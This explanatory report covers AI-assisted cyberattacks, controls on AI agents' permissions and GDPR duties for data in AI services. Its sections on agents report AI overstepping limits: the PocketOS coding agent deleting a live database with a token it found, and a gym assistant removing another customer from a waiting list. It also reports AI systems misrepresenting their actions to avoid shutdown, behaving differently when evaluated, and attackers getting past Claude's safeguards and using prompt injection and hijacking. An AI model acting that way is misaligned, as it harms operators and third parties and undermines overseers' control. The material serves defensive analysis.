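There is more outside evidence for a campaign against Mexican government bodies, because Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's own records. According to Check Point, one operator broke into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Sophos classifies the scripts the AI wrote as AI-generated and other parts of the campaign as AI-orchestrated, so analysts may need to label each stage of an attack separately.

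The size of the theft is disputed. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) gives Gambit's figures of 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so there can't be one record per living resident. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, which gave it a reason to want attention.

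The evidence for one of the intrusions, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, is stronger because a second company examined it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from the attack, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos found that Claude had identified a server leading towards the utility's control systems, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. An automated attempt to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. But the AI had reduced days or weeks of work on attack tools to hours, which left the utility less time to notice the intruder.

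Claude Code was an actor for the attackers, GTG-1002, because they gave it tools and let it choose many of the steps, but for the victims it was a tool used by an attacker. The victims had not given Claude Code any access, so they could not reduce its permissions or add an approval step.

### What victims and providers can see and stop

Since the attacked organisation can't configure the attacker's model, it has to rely on controls, such as identity checks, at the points where the attack reaches its own people and systems. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that breaks into mailboxes and uses AI to read up to 5,000 emails, pick out payment details and deadlines, and draft a fraudulent request in the victim's writing style. It can also send a fake invitation to an urgent meeting shortly before the request arrives. Staff can't detect such a request by looking for bad spelling,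 but a clerk who calls the supplier on a number already on file can still stop the payment.

Patching speed matters because attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they understand it. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable. Check Point describes a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running language models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement, before anyone had published working attack code. Check Point suspects that attackers now use AI to build attacks directly from such announcements. A company that patches weekly still waits three or four days on average for the next round, so it also needs a way to take an exposed system offline or restrict access to it until it is patched.

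The company can also look for the results of an attack, such as one account signing in to many machines or copying an entire customer table, without knowing whether an AI is responsible. It may not be able to tell from the pace. Anthropic saw GTG-1002 carry out several operations a second, faster than any person could, but Anthropic was seeing the activity against all the targets combined. Three operations a second spread evenly over 30 victims would be one every ten seconds for each, which could pass for a busy administrator.

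An AI provider can see an attacker's prompts and close the account. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The attackers most often used Claude to help develop tools, and 69% did so. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, but they had the highest average risk scores. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. It also has a verification programme so that legitimate defenders can keep doing work that resembles an attack.

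The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so it can't show how many Anthropic missed.

A provider can act late even when it has the attacker's prompts. In the Mexican case, Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got past its safeguards. Claims Journal describes Anthropic's investigation and account bans as a response to Gambit's claims. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests, whereas Check Point reports that one of them, GPT-4.1, analysed stolen data. Both accounts could be partly true, because a model may refuse to help with a break-in but summarise a stolen database when nothing indicates that it is stolen.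 Neither the provider nor the victim sees both the request and the victim's network.

Check Point says that every operation in its digest was exposed by attackers' mistakes or provider monitoring, and never by the victims' own controls. This probably makes those controls look less effective than they are, because a company that stops an intruder may never learn that the intruder used AI, so its case wouldn't appear in a report on AI attacks. Check Point's warning about attackers who run their own models is harder to answer, since no provider is monitoring their use.

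Attackers with stolen keys are a partial exception. Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation that collected access keys for AI services and had more than 900 confirmed victims. Check Point thinks the criminals probably want to run attacks that appear to come from the keys' owners. An organisation can guard against this by keeping a list of its AI keys, setting alerts for unusual use, and making sure someone can cancel a key at night.

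### New controls, or faster use of old ones

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers mainly use AI to carry out familiar techniques more quickly. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* quotes Verizon's view that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's study involved uncommon techniques. SecurityWeek adds that when attackers used AI to develop malware or other tools, a median of 55 known examples already did the same job. Dragos found no new techniques at the water utility.

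These findings are not fully independent, because Verizon worked with Anthropic on its AI analysis and used some of the results from Guru and colleagues. Verizon's wider breach figures are also weak evidence about AI. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 13% with stolen or misused credentials, and partly attributes this to attackers' growing use of AI. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Devdiscourse's headline calls these breaches "AI-related", although a breach that starts with a software flaw need not involve AI.

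In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believes an attacker used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the code widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. A victim would have had to limit what an intruder could reach after breaking in, because faster patching doesn't help when the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw.

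Guru and colleagues argue that counting techniques misses the main change. GTG-1002 used about 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in using an agent that linked the techniques together and decided what to do next, and the catalogue has no entry for this. Anthropic later concluded in its September 2026 threat report, according to CyberScoop, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If so, a small organisation can no longer assume that only well-funded attackers can carry out a complex intrusion.

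The evidence may also become outdated quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that, apart from one case of copying a model, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models. Check Point cites a test on the Firefox browser in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks and the newer Claude Mythos produced 181. Models that find flaws can also help software makers fix them, but customers are protected only once they install the fix. According to eSecurity Planet, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

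For most organisations, the priority is to use existing controls faster and add a few others, such as monitoring traffic to AI services and protecting AI keys. The hardest deadline to meet may be for responding to alarms. If an intruder gets in at 6 p.m. and the security team starts at 9 a.m., the intruder has 15 hours before the team sees the alert. In Anthropic's example, GTG-1002's agent needed at most six hours to extract and sort a database.

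A company without a night shift could let software disconnect a computer automatically when an alarm sounds, but it makes more sense to do this only for alarms that are rarely false, such as a login to a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use. Doing it for every alarm from the sensitive detector described earlier would cut off about 100 harmless users or machines a day.

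## Controlling an AI system that acts with its own access

An organisation controls the permissions of its own agents, but not those of an attacker's agent. Suppose the housing association replaces its repairs assistant with an agent that reads tenants' requests, books contractors and pays their invoices. Someone at the association has to grant each of these permissions, and can limit or remove it.

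In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. Paying invoices would probably not qualify as such a task. But the guidance also describes controls for high-stakes actions, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

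### From model output to action

A language model only produces text. The software around it gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To send an engineer to a broken boiler, the model writes a request that names the booking tool, the job and the date. The software attaches a credential, usually an access token (a string of characters that grants access), and passes the request to the contractor's booking system. That system checks the token and makes the booking. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes another request or stops.

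In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues describe a similar loop, which may run many times in one task. They are considering existing standards for it, including OAuth, which governs how one system issues another a token with defined rights.

The booking system typically checks whether the token is valid and covers the action. It has no information about why the agent is booking an engineer or whether anybody asked for one. An instruction to the model such as "never pay more than £500" therefore gives much weaker protection than the same limit in the payment system, which applies whatever the model writes.

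A model can use a token through its tools without seeing the token itself. If the software keeps tokens out of the model's reach, a hijacked model can still misuse them this way but can't send them to an attacker. This is harder to arrange for an agent that runs commands on a computer, because it can search the disk for tokens that people have left there.

### Three causes of a harmful act

An agent makes a mistake within its permissions when it attempts the right task with the right access and gets something wrong. The repairs agent might misread a decimal point and pay £5,400 on an invoice for £540.

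In a hijacking, an attacker controls what the agent does or acts under its name. The attacker might use prompt injection, steal the agent's credentials or compromise a tool that the agent relies on. The six agencies also warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker may only have to describe a malicious tool persuasively.

An agent takes an uninstructed step when it goes beyond its task and neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case from Australia. A user's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting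 list and couldn't put them back.

An investigator can distinguish a mistake from an uninstructed step by asking whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent had got its facts right. Paying the invoice was part of the repairs agent's job and only the amount was wrong, so the association could catch the error by comparing each payment with the original quote. Removing a stranger from a waiting list was never part of booking a class, so the gym needed to stop one customer's software from changing another customer's place.

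AI systems also take uninstructed steps in tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. This rate can't be applied to an office agent, because it depends on the model, the task and the safeguards in place.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, and this clustering may be more useful than the rate. If the actions had fallen independently across the runs, they would have affected about 18 on average. Either some runs gave the agent more reason to go online, or an agent that had done it once was more likely to do it again. In both cases, it makes sense to halt a run at the first unsanctioned action instead of blocking that action and letting the agent continue.

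### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account of how Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the event to 24 April 2026. The agent deleted the database with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume, so the command deleted those too, and PocketOS was down for 30 hours.

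According to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the token was on a developer's machine and covered the whole account. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab describes the API's process as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a command that changes something.

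Railway later recovered the data and gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway is also reassessing how finely customers can restrict a token.

The deletion is hard to assign to a single cause. It looks like a mistake within the agent's permissions, because the token allowed it. But the agent had obtained the token on its own, and nobody appears to have asked it to delete the live database. "Uninstructed step" therefore fits better, and it draws attention to the token as well as the agent's judgement. Even with the same model, PocketOS could have avoided the loss with a token that had expired or didn't cover the live database, and Railway could have avoided it by delaying API deletions or reduced it by storing backups elsewhere.

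### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent may act as a confused deputy, using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a contractor adds a line to an invoice asking the repairs agent to confirm the door code for a flat where the contractor has no job. The agent can look up every door code because it arranges access for repairs. It requests the code under its own credentials, and the records system grants the request because the agent is authorised. The agent then sends the code to the contractor, who has obtained it without stealing a password.

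The records system checked only the agent's rights. It should also have checked whether the contractor was entitled to the code.

To apply this rule, the records system has to identify who is behind each request. Booth and colleagues want to link users' identities to the agents that act for them, but they list how to handle "on behalf of" requests as an open question. They also ask how to treat answers that combine several sources. For example, a manager may be allowed to see the staff rota and the number of people on sick leave in each team, but an agent that combines the two could reveal who is ill.

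Checking both sets of rights doesn't help when the person behind the request has broad access. If the finance director asks an agent to summarise her inbox, a hostile email in it may let an attacker use her rights. David C's rule, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would prevent this, but the agent could then do very little for the director after reading a stranger's email.

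One way round the problem is to divide the work. The six agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. A reader with no access to payments could extract the invoice number, amount and date from an email, and an actuator could receive only those three values. The email could still contain a false amount, but it couldn't give the actuator a new task.

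The timing of the check matters too. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent uses another company's scheduling component, and the organisation checks its access only at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on the start-up check, so the attacker reaches account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request and isolating the agents from one another would have made the attack much harder.

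### What each control does about each cause

| Control | Mistake within permissions | Hijacking | Uninstructed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Shows which agent made it | Makes impersonation harder; lets staff cut off one agent | Shows which agent took it |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reduce what the agent can get wrong | Leave less to steal, for less time | Leave fewer powers to use in unexpected ways |
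| Limits on amount and rate | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss |
| Network allowlist | Little effect | Blocks data from going to an unlisted server | Blocks unplanned connections |
| Approval of irreversible acts | Works if the approver checks the details | Works if the approver sees the real action | Works if the agent can't decide what needs approval |
| Reversible operations | Undo the damage | Undo changes, but can't recall stolen data | Undo the damage |
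| Logs the agent can't alter | Show what went wrong | Help to show where the instruction came from | Help to show that nobody gave the instruction |

The six agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent shares. If the association's booking and payment agents used one account, the log would not show which of them had paid a false invoice, and closing the account would stop both.

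Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. Booth and colleagues' paper is mostly questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. Galluzzo (2026) says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The initial work will leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help a gym whose customers send their own AI assistants.

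A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A year-long token that leaks at a random moment is useful to a thief for six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. But a hijacked agent can use a fresh token at once, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so the credential's scope has to limit what the agent can do before the token expires. The agencies recommend issuing credentials that expire when a job ends, requiring a new one for each high-impact action, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

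Choosing the right scope is difficult because nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, as Booth and colleagues point out. The association could start the agent with almost no access and record which requests its systems refuse. After a few weeks, the head of repairs could grant the permissions that real jobs required. This takes longer than granting all access at the start, but it gives the association a reason for each permission.

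A limit on each payment isn't enough without a limit on the total. If the repairs agent can approve invoices of up to £500, a fraudster can divide a false bill for £20,000 into 40 invoices. With a total limit of £3,000 a day, the fraud would take nearly a week, and the association could lose at most £6,000 over a weekend when nobody was checking payments. The total limit also has to allow for ordinary work. After a storm, the agent might reach £3,000 by lunchtime, so someone needs the authority to raise the limit for a day.

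A network allowlist is a list of the addresses an agent's computer may contact, with everything else blocked. It would stop the repairs agent from sending tenancy records to an unfamiliar server. It would also stop many unsanctioned actions on the internet, provided the agent couldn't edit the list. However, data can still be stolen through an allowed service. If the agent has to email contractors, an attacker may be able to make it email out the records, so the association would also need to restrict who can receive its messages.

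Human approval is practical if the organisation requires it only for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, six of them irreversible. At five minutes each, checking the six takes half an hour, while checking all 400 would take 33 hours. The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They specifically say that a person should review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it.

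The approver should see the command itself as well as the agent's explanation, because a hijacked agent could describe deleting a customer database as "removing unused files". For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents, and for high stakes they add a person. Approval by several agents gives less protection if they all run on the same model, since a text that deceives one may deceive the rest.

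Reversible operations are valuable because staff can undo what an agent did without knowing why it did it, but they have to notice in time. If deletions become permanent after 48 hours, anything deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is lost at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The agent also must not be able to empty the recycle bin. Some actions can't be undone, but an organisation can often delay them. For example, the repairs agent's emails could wait ten minutes in a queue where staff can cancel them.

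Without logs, an investigator may not be able to tell the three causes apart, although logs don't directly prevent anything. A useful log records the text the agent read, the tool it called, the credential it used, who made the request and who approved it. If a contractor's invoice contained the instruction to send a door code, the log should show that text entering the model's input just before the request. If no such text appears, and no member of staff asked for the code, it becomes more likely that the agent took the step without being instructed to.

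The services that an agent uses should write these records in a place where the agent has no write access. Each new log entry can also include a hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere will expose the change. However, the agencies note that agents generate huge, repetitive logs, and that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so running the task again may not reproduce the event.

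### Comparing agents with human insiders

An insider threat comes from someone who already has legitimate access. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Read literally, this excludes software. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, but the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the guide as a framework for governing agents. However, the May guidance, which CISA co-wrote, says an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

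Many companies already treat AI agents as a form of insider risk, at least in vendors' surveys. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 78% of the companies include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, and that 95% had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system in the previous 12 months.

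The 95% figure is a poor measure of danger because it counts any link, however minor. It is also somewhat at odds with the 78% figure. If 570 of the 600 companies reported a link and 132 don't count agents as insiders, at least 102 companies must be in both groups. "Linked" may therefore include incidents in which an AI system was involved but an employee was the cause.

The survey's breakdown of incidents is more informative. Executives at the 587 companies that had an insider incident attributed, on average, 43% of incidents to accidents or carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate acts by the same group, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. The executives were answering a company that sells security products, and nobody appears to have checked their answers against incident records.

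Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* reports a lower figure from a survey by another security company, Gurucul, in which 45% of organisations classify AI copilots and generative AI tools as insider risk. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because their questions differed and a copilot that drafts text has very different access from an agent that makes payments.

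Comparing an agent to an employee is most useful for deciding what access to give it. A company that wouldn't let one employee both create a supplier and pay it shouldn't let one agent do so. It should also cancel an agent's credentials when the agent's work ends, as it would for an employee who leaves. The company can monitor agents as it monitors employees, but it will face the same main difficulty. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

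The comparison starts to fail on motive. In the same article, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. Negligence roughly matches an agent's mistake, and compromise matches a hijacking, but none of the three fits well when an agent takes a step nobody instructed it to take. The gym assistant had no grudge against the customer on the waiting list, and a manager looking for signs of resentment or money trouble would have found none. The lack of a human motive doesn't make an agent's own reports trustworthy, however. The six agencies report that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down, and they recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with the ones its operators approved.

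An agent also can't be deterred the way an employee can. The risk of dismissal or prosecution may stop an employee from stealing, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. A warning in its instructions may change its behaviour, but only as any other instruction might. The people who grant its permissions can be held to account, which is a good reason for the register to name an owner. In the Trellix survey, 69% of respondents said they worried about their own liability.

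Slow detection can do more harm when an AI agent is involved, because agents act quickly. Trellix's respondents said their companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In those 15 hours, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 5,400 actions, far more than a careless clerk could. Limits and delays therefore have to work before anybody notices a problem. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asks for a means to interrupt or halt agents. An alarm could halt an agent automatically by suspending its credentials. Doing this by mistake will usually cause less harm than mistakenly locking out an employee.

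Using copies of one agent changes how losses are distributed. Suppose 20 offices each have a clerk who pays invoices, and a forged invoice has a 5% chance of fooling each clerk independently. If a fraudster sends it to all 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one clerk pays, but the most likely number of payments is one. Now suppose all 20 offices use copies of one agent, and the forgery has a 5% chance of fooling the agent. If the copies always respond alike, there is a 95% chance that no office pays and a 5% chance that all 20 do. The average loss is the same, but the worst case is much more likely.

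The fraudster can also improve the odds by getting access to the same agent and trying different forgeries on it before sending any, which is harder to do with clerks. The organisation can test the agent too, running one copy thousands of times and then correcting every copy at once, which no training course can do for 20 clerks. But the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so the organisation still needs to limit what each copy can spend, even if the test results are good.

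## Protecting data that an AI system processes

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't protect the data it reads. Even an assistant that can only answer questions sends text to a model, and copies of that text can remain in several places. Data can leak from any of those places even if nobody attacks the system.

### One letter's path through an AI service

Suppose a tenant sends her housing association a doctor's letter saying that she has epilepsy and needs a ground-floor flat. A housing officer saves it in a folder that the association's AI assistant can search, and later asks the assistant which tenants need ground-floor flats.

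The assistant finds the letter through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's prompt. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), describes the usual method. Software divides each document into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database stores the passages and their vectors. When the officer asks a question, the software turns it into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and sends them to the language model with the question.

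The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national data protection authorities, published *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* in 2025. The EDPB states that outside contractors wrote the report and that it may not reflect the board's position. The report describes how data moves through a hosted model. The provider's software receives the prompt, and the model generates an answer. The provider may log both and may add them to its training data. Which copies exist depends on the provider's terms and the customer's settings.

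| Stage | Who may hold a copy | How it could leak without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The officer, in a chat history, and the provider | The officer pastes in the whole letter when one sentence would do |
| Retrieval index | The association, or a company that runs the index for it | A colleague who can't open the folder gets a passage from it in an answer |
| Model | The company that hosts the model, and any cloud company it uses | The host sends the text to an outside tool that the association doesn't know about |
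| Output | The officer, and anyone who receives the answer | A list for a removal firm includes the diagnosis |
| Log | The provider, and the association if it keeps its own | An engineer opens the log to fix an unrelated fault |
| Human review | The provider's staff or contractors | A reviewer copies the letter into a report about a bad answer |
| Retention | Whoever runs the archives and backups | The association deletes the letter, but someone restores it from a backup |
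| Training | The provider, in a dataset and possibly in a new model | The model repeats details to another customer |

The EDPB's contractors recommend human review to catch sensitive outputs, but this safeguard can give one more person access to the letter. They also warn that logs can reveal more as they accumulate. A reader could learn far more from a year of questions about one tenant's rent, health and neighbours than from any single document.

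Germany's federal data protection commissioner warns that personal data a model has memorised in training can leak unintentionally as well as through a deliberate attack, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*.

### How much confidential data enters AI services

An employee who pastes the doctor's letter into a personal chatbot account gives the letter to a company that has no contract with the association. This is a leak even if nobody there reads it. Good figures on how often this happens are hard to find.

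TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports that 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files uploaded to generative AI tools contain confidential company information. The figures come from Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring employees' AI use. According to its *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025), the company analysed a million prompts and 20,000 files from April to June 2025, collecting them through a browser extension at organisations in the US and UK.

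Harmonic counted sensitive material wherever employees sent it, so these percentages are not leak rates. It says 47.8% of the material went through ChatGPT Enterprise, a business service that the employer may have approved, and 26.3% went through the free version of ChatGPT.

Harmonic gives no error rate for the software that labels material as sensitive. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, false alarms would make up more than a fifth of the 4.37%. But the true rate elsewhere could be higher, because the extension couldn't see mobile apps and Harmonic thinks its customers may be more security-conscious than most.

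Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* (2025) gives a higher figure for files, 26.4%, for July to September 2025. The rise could reflect a change in Harmonic's customers as well as in their behaviour. The company's press release, *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data*, attributes 12% of that quarter's exposures to personal accounts, a figure that comes closer to measuring unapproved use.

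People also misapply the figures. Rob Juncker of Mimecast, another security company, told a conference that 100 users each sending 20 prompts a day would expose 80 prompts and about 400 files, according to TechTarget. He seems to have applied the rate for files to the 2,000 prompts. Harmonic's sample contained one file for every 50 prompts, so 2,000 prompts would come with 40 files, of which about nine would be sensitive.

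The more independent figures come from surveys of employees. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that almost half admit to using AI in ways that break company policy, including by uploading sensitive information to free public tools. According to TechInformed, the researchers worked with the consultancy KPMG and surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The school's summary doesn't separate uploads from other breaches of policy, so it doesn't show how many people uploaded sensitive information.

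In a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe, 43% of respondents said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey by the login security company Okta, 16% said they share login credentials. An employer can change a password that was shared with a chatbot, even though it can't be sure of deleting the old one from the provider's logs.

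The survey figures and Harmonic's measure different things. Check Point's customers averaged 78 prompts per employee over two months. If each prompt independently had a 4.37% chance of containing something sensitive, 97% of employees would send at least one sensitive prompt in that time. The surveys' figures may be lower because a minority of staff send most of the sensitive material, or because people don't recognise or admit what they send. The surveys also focus on unapproved sharing, whereas Harmonic counts approved services too.

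Nobody independent of the vendors appears to have examined the prompts themselves to measure how often they contain confidential data. An employer could label a random sample of prompts from its own approved service. If 12 of 300 prompts contained confidential data, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 7%. The employer should tell staff beforehand, since somebody will read what they wrote.

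### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a controller as the person or body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor as one that processes the data on the controller's behalf. Software can't be either, so listing the assistant as a data processor in the register doesn't settle who is legally responsible for the letter. The UK's version of the GDPR makes the same basic division.

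In the simplest arrangement, the housing association is the controller and the company that supplies the assistant is its processor. If a different company hosts the model, that company is a further processor. But a company's status depends on what it does with the data, so one vendor can be a processor for some work and a controller for other work.

*Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from France's data protection authority (CNIL), says a provider may be a data controller if it develops an AI system on its own initiative and selects the training data itself. Its examples include a company that trains a chatbot on public web pages and a provider that adapts an existing model for its own purposes, using data it assembled itself.

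A vendor that uses the doctor's letter only to answer the officer's question is therefore a processor. If it also uses the letter to train a model for other customers, it becomes the controller for that training under Article 28 of the GDPR, even if it had no permission to use the letter that way. If the contract does permit the training, the association still needs a lawful reason to share the letter for that purpose, because the tenant supplied it to get a suitable flat.

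A vendor that adapts a model by training it on the association's records can remain a processor, rather than become a controller, if it does so on the association's instructions and for the association's use alone. Contracts that let a vendor use data to "improve our services" are harder to classify. The phrase could cover fixing a fault in the association's assistant, which is work on the association's behalf. It could also cover developing a feature for every customer, which looks more like the vendor's own purpose.

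The association can also create new duties for itself. In another of CNIL's examples, a video streaming platform trains a recommendation system on customer data it first collected to run its service. CNIL treats the training as new processing, for which the platform is responsible. An association that trained a model on ten years of repair emails would be in a similar position.

### Article 28 contracts and impact assessments

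Article 28 requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and have a written contract with them. The contract must set out the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data, and whose data it is. It must also include several duties, some details of which still need to be settled for an AI service.

| The processor must | What to settle for an AI service |
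|---|---|
| Process data only on documented instructions | Whether the instructions allow logging, human review or training |
| Bind people with access to confidentiality | Whether this covers outside reviewers |
| Get authorisation before using further processors | Who hosts the model, and how long the customer has to object to a change |
| Help the controller answer people's requests about their data | How to find one person's data in prompts, logs and the index |
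| Delete or return the data when the service ends | When to delete prompts and logs while the service continues |
| Provide information and allow audits | Whether an auditor can inspect logs and training records |

The duty to delete applies only when the service ends, so if a contract runs for five years and sets no earlier limit, the vendor could accumulate five years of prompts. The GDPR also prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but the customer has to decide how many days that is.

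An employee's personal chatbot account is not normally covered by such a contract. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental and unauthorised disclosure, so pasting the letter into that account may count as a breach and require the association to notify the authorities.

The controller must complete an impact assessment, which is a written study, before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The GDPR specifically requires one for large-scale processing of health data and other sensitive categories, and for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An employer whose CV screener rejects applicants automatically would probably need one. Whether the housing association needs one may depend on how many medical letters the assistant can search.

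The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. A threat model can supply much of the material on risks, but it may not cover whether the assistant needs medical letters at all, which the assessment must consider. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, so events that prompt a review of an AI system's roles, such as a new data source, should prompt a review of the assessment too.

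These rules may change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes plans to simplify impact assessments and breach reporting. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the proposal was still before the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, in June 2026. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that the EDPB and the European Commission will issue joint guidelines during 2026 on how data protection law and the AI Act interact.

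### Minimisation and access control

The simplest way to protect the doctor's letter is to store it where the assistant cannot read it. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. The officer needs to know that the tenant requires a ground-floor flat, so the association could record that one fact and leave the letter out of the searchable folder.

If the assistant needs the case history, the association can replace the tenant's name with a code and store the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. This reduces the harm from a leak, but a rare illness and a street name might still identify the tenant.

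RAG can help too. The DSK notes that the facts come mainly from the documents, so an organisation may be able to use a smaller model on its own computers. The letter then needn't go to an outside provider, but the association has to secure the model.

Access control limits who can get the data that remains. The DSK points out that an organisation can set access rights for the documents and the database, but can't control which users get which information from the model itself. The software therefore has to check a user's access rights before a passage enters the prompt. When a repairs clerk asks a question, the software should look up which documents the clerk may open and search only those.

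The association could instead let the assistant search everything and filter its answers. A filter might look for names and medical terms, but "she can't use stairs because of her seizures" reveals the diagnosis without the word "epilepsy", and so does "yes" if a clerk asks whether a named tenant has epilepsy. To catch these answers, the filter would need a record of what each reader is allowed to learn, and software with that record can apply those limits before retrieval.

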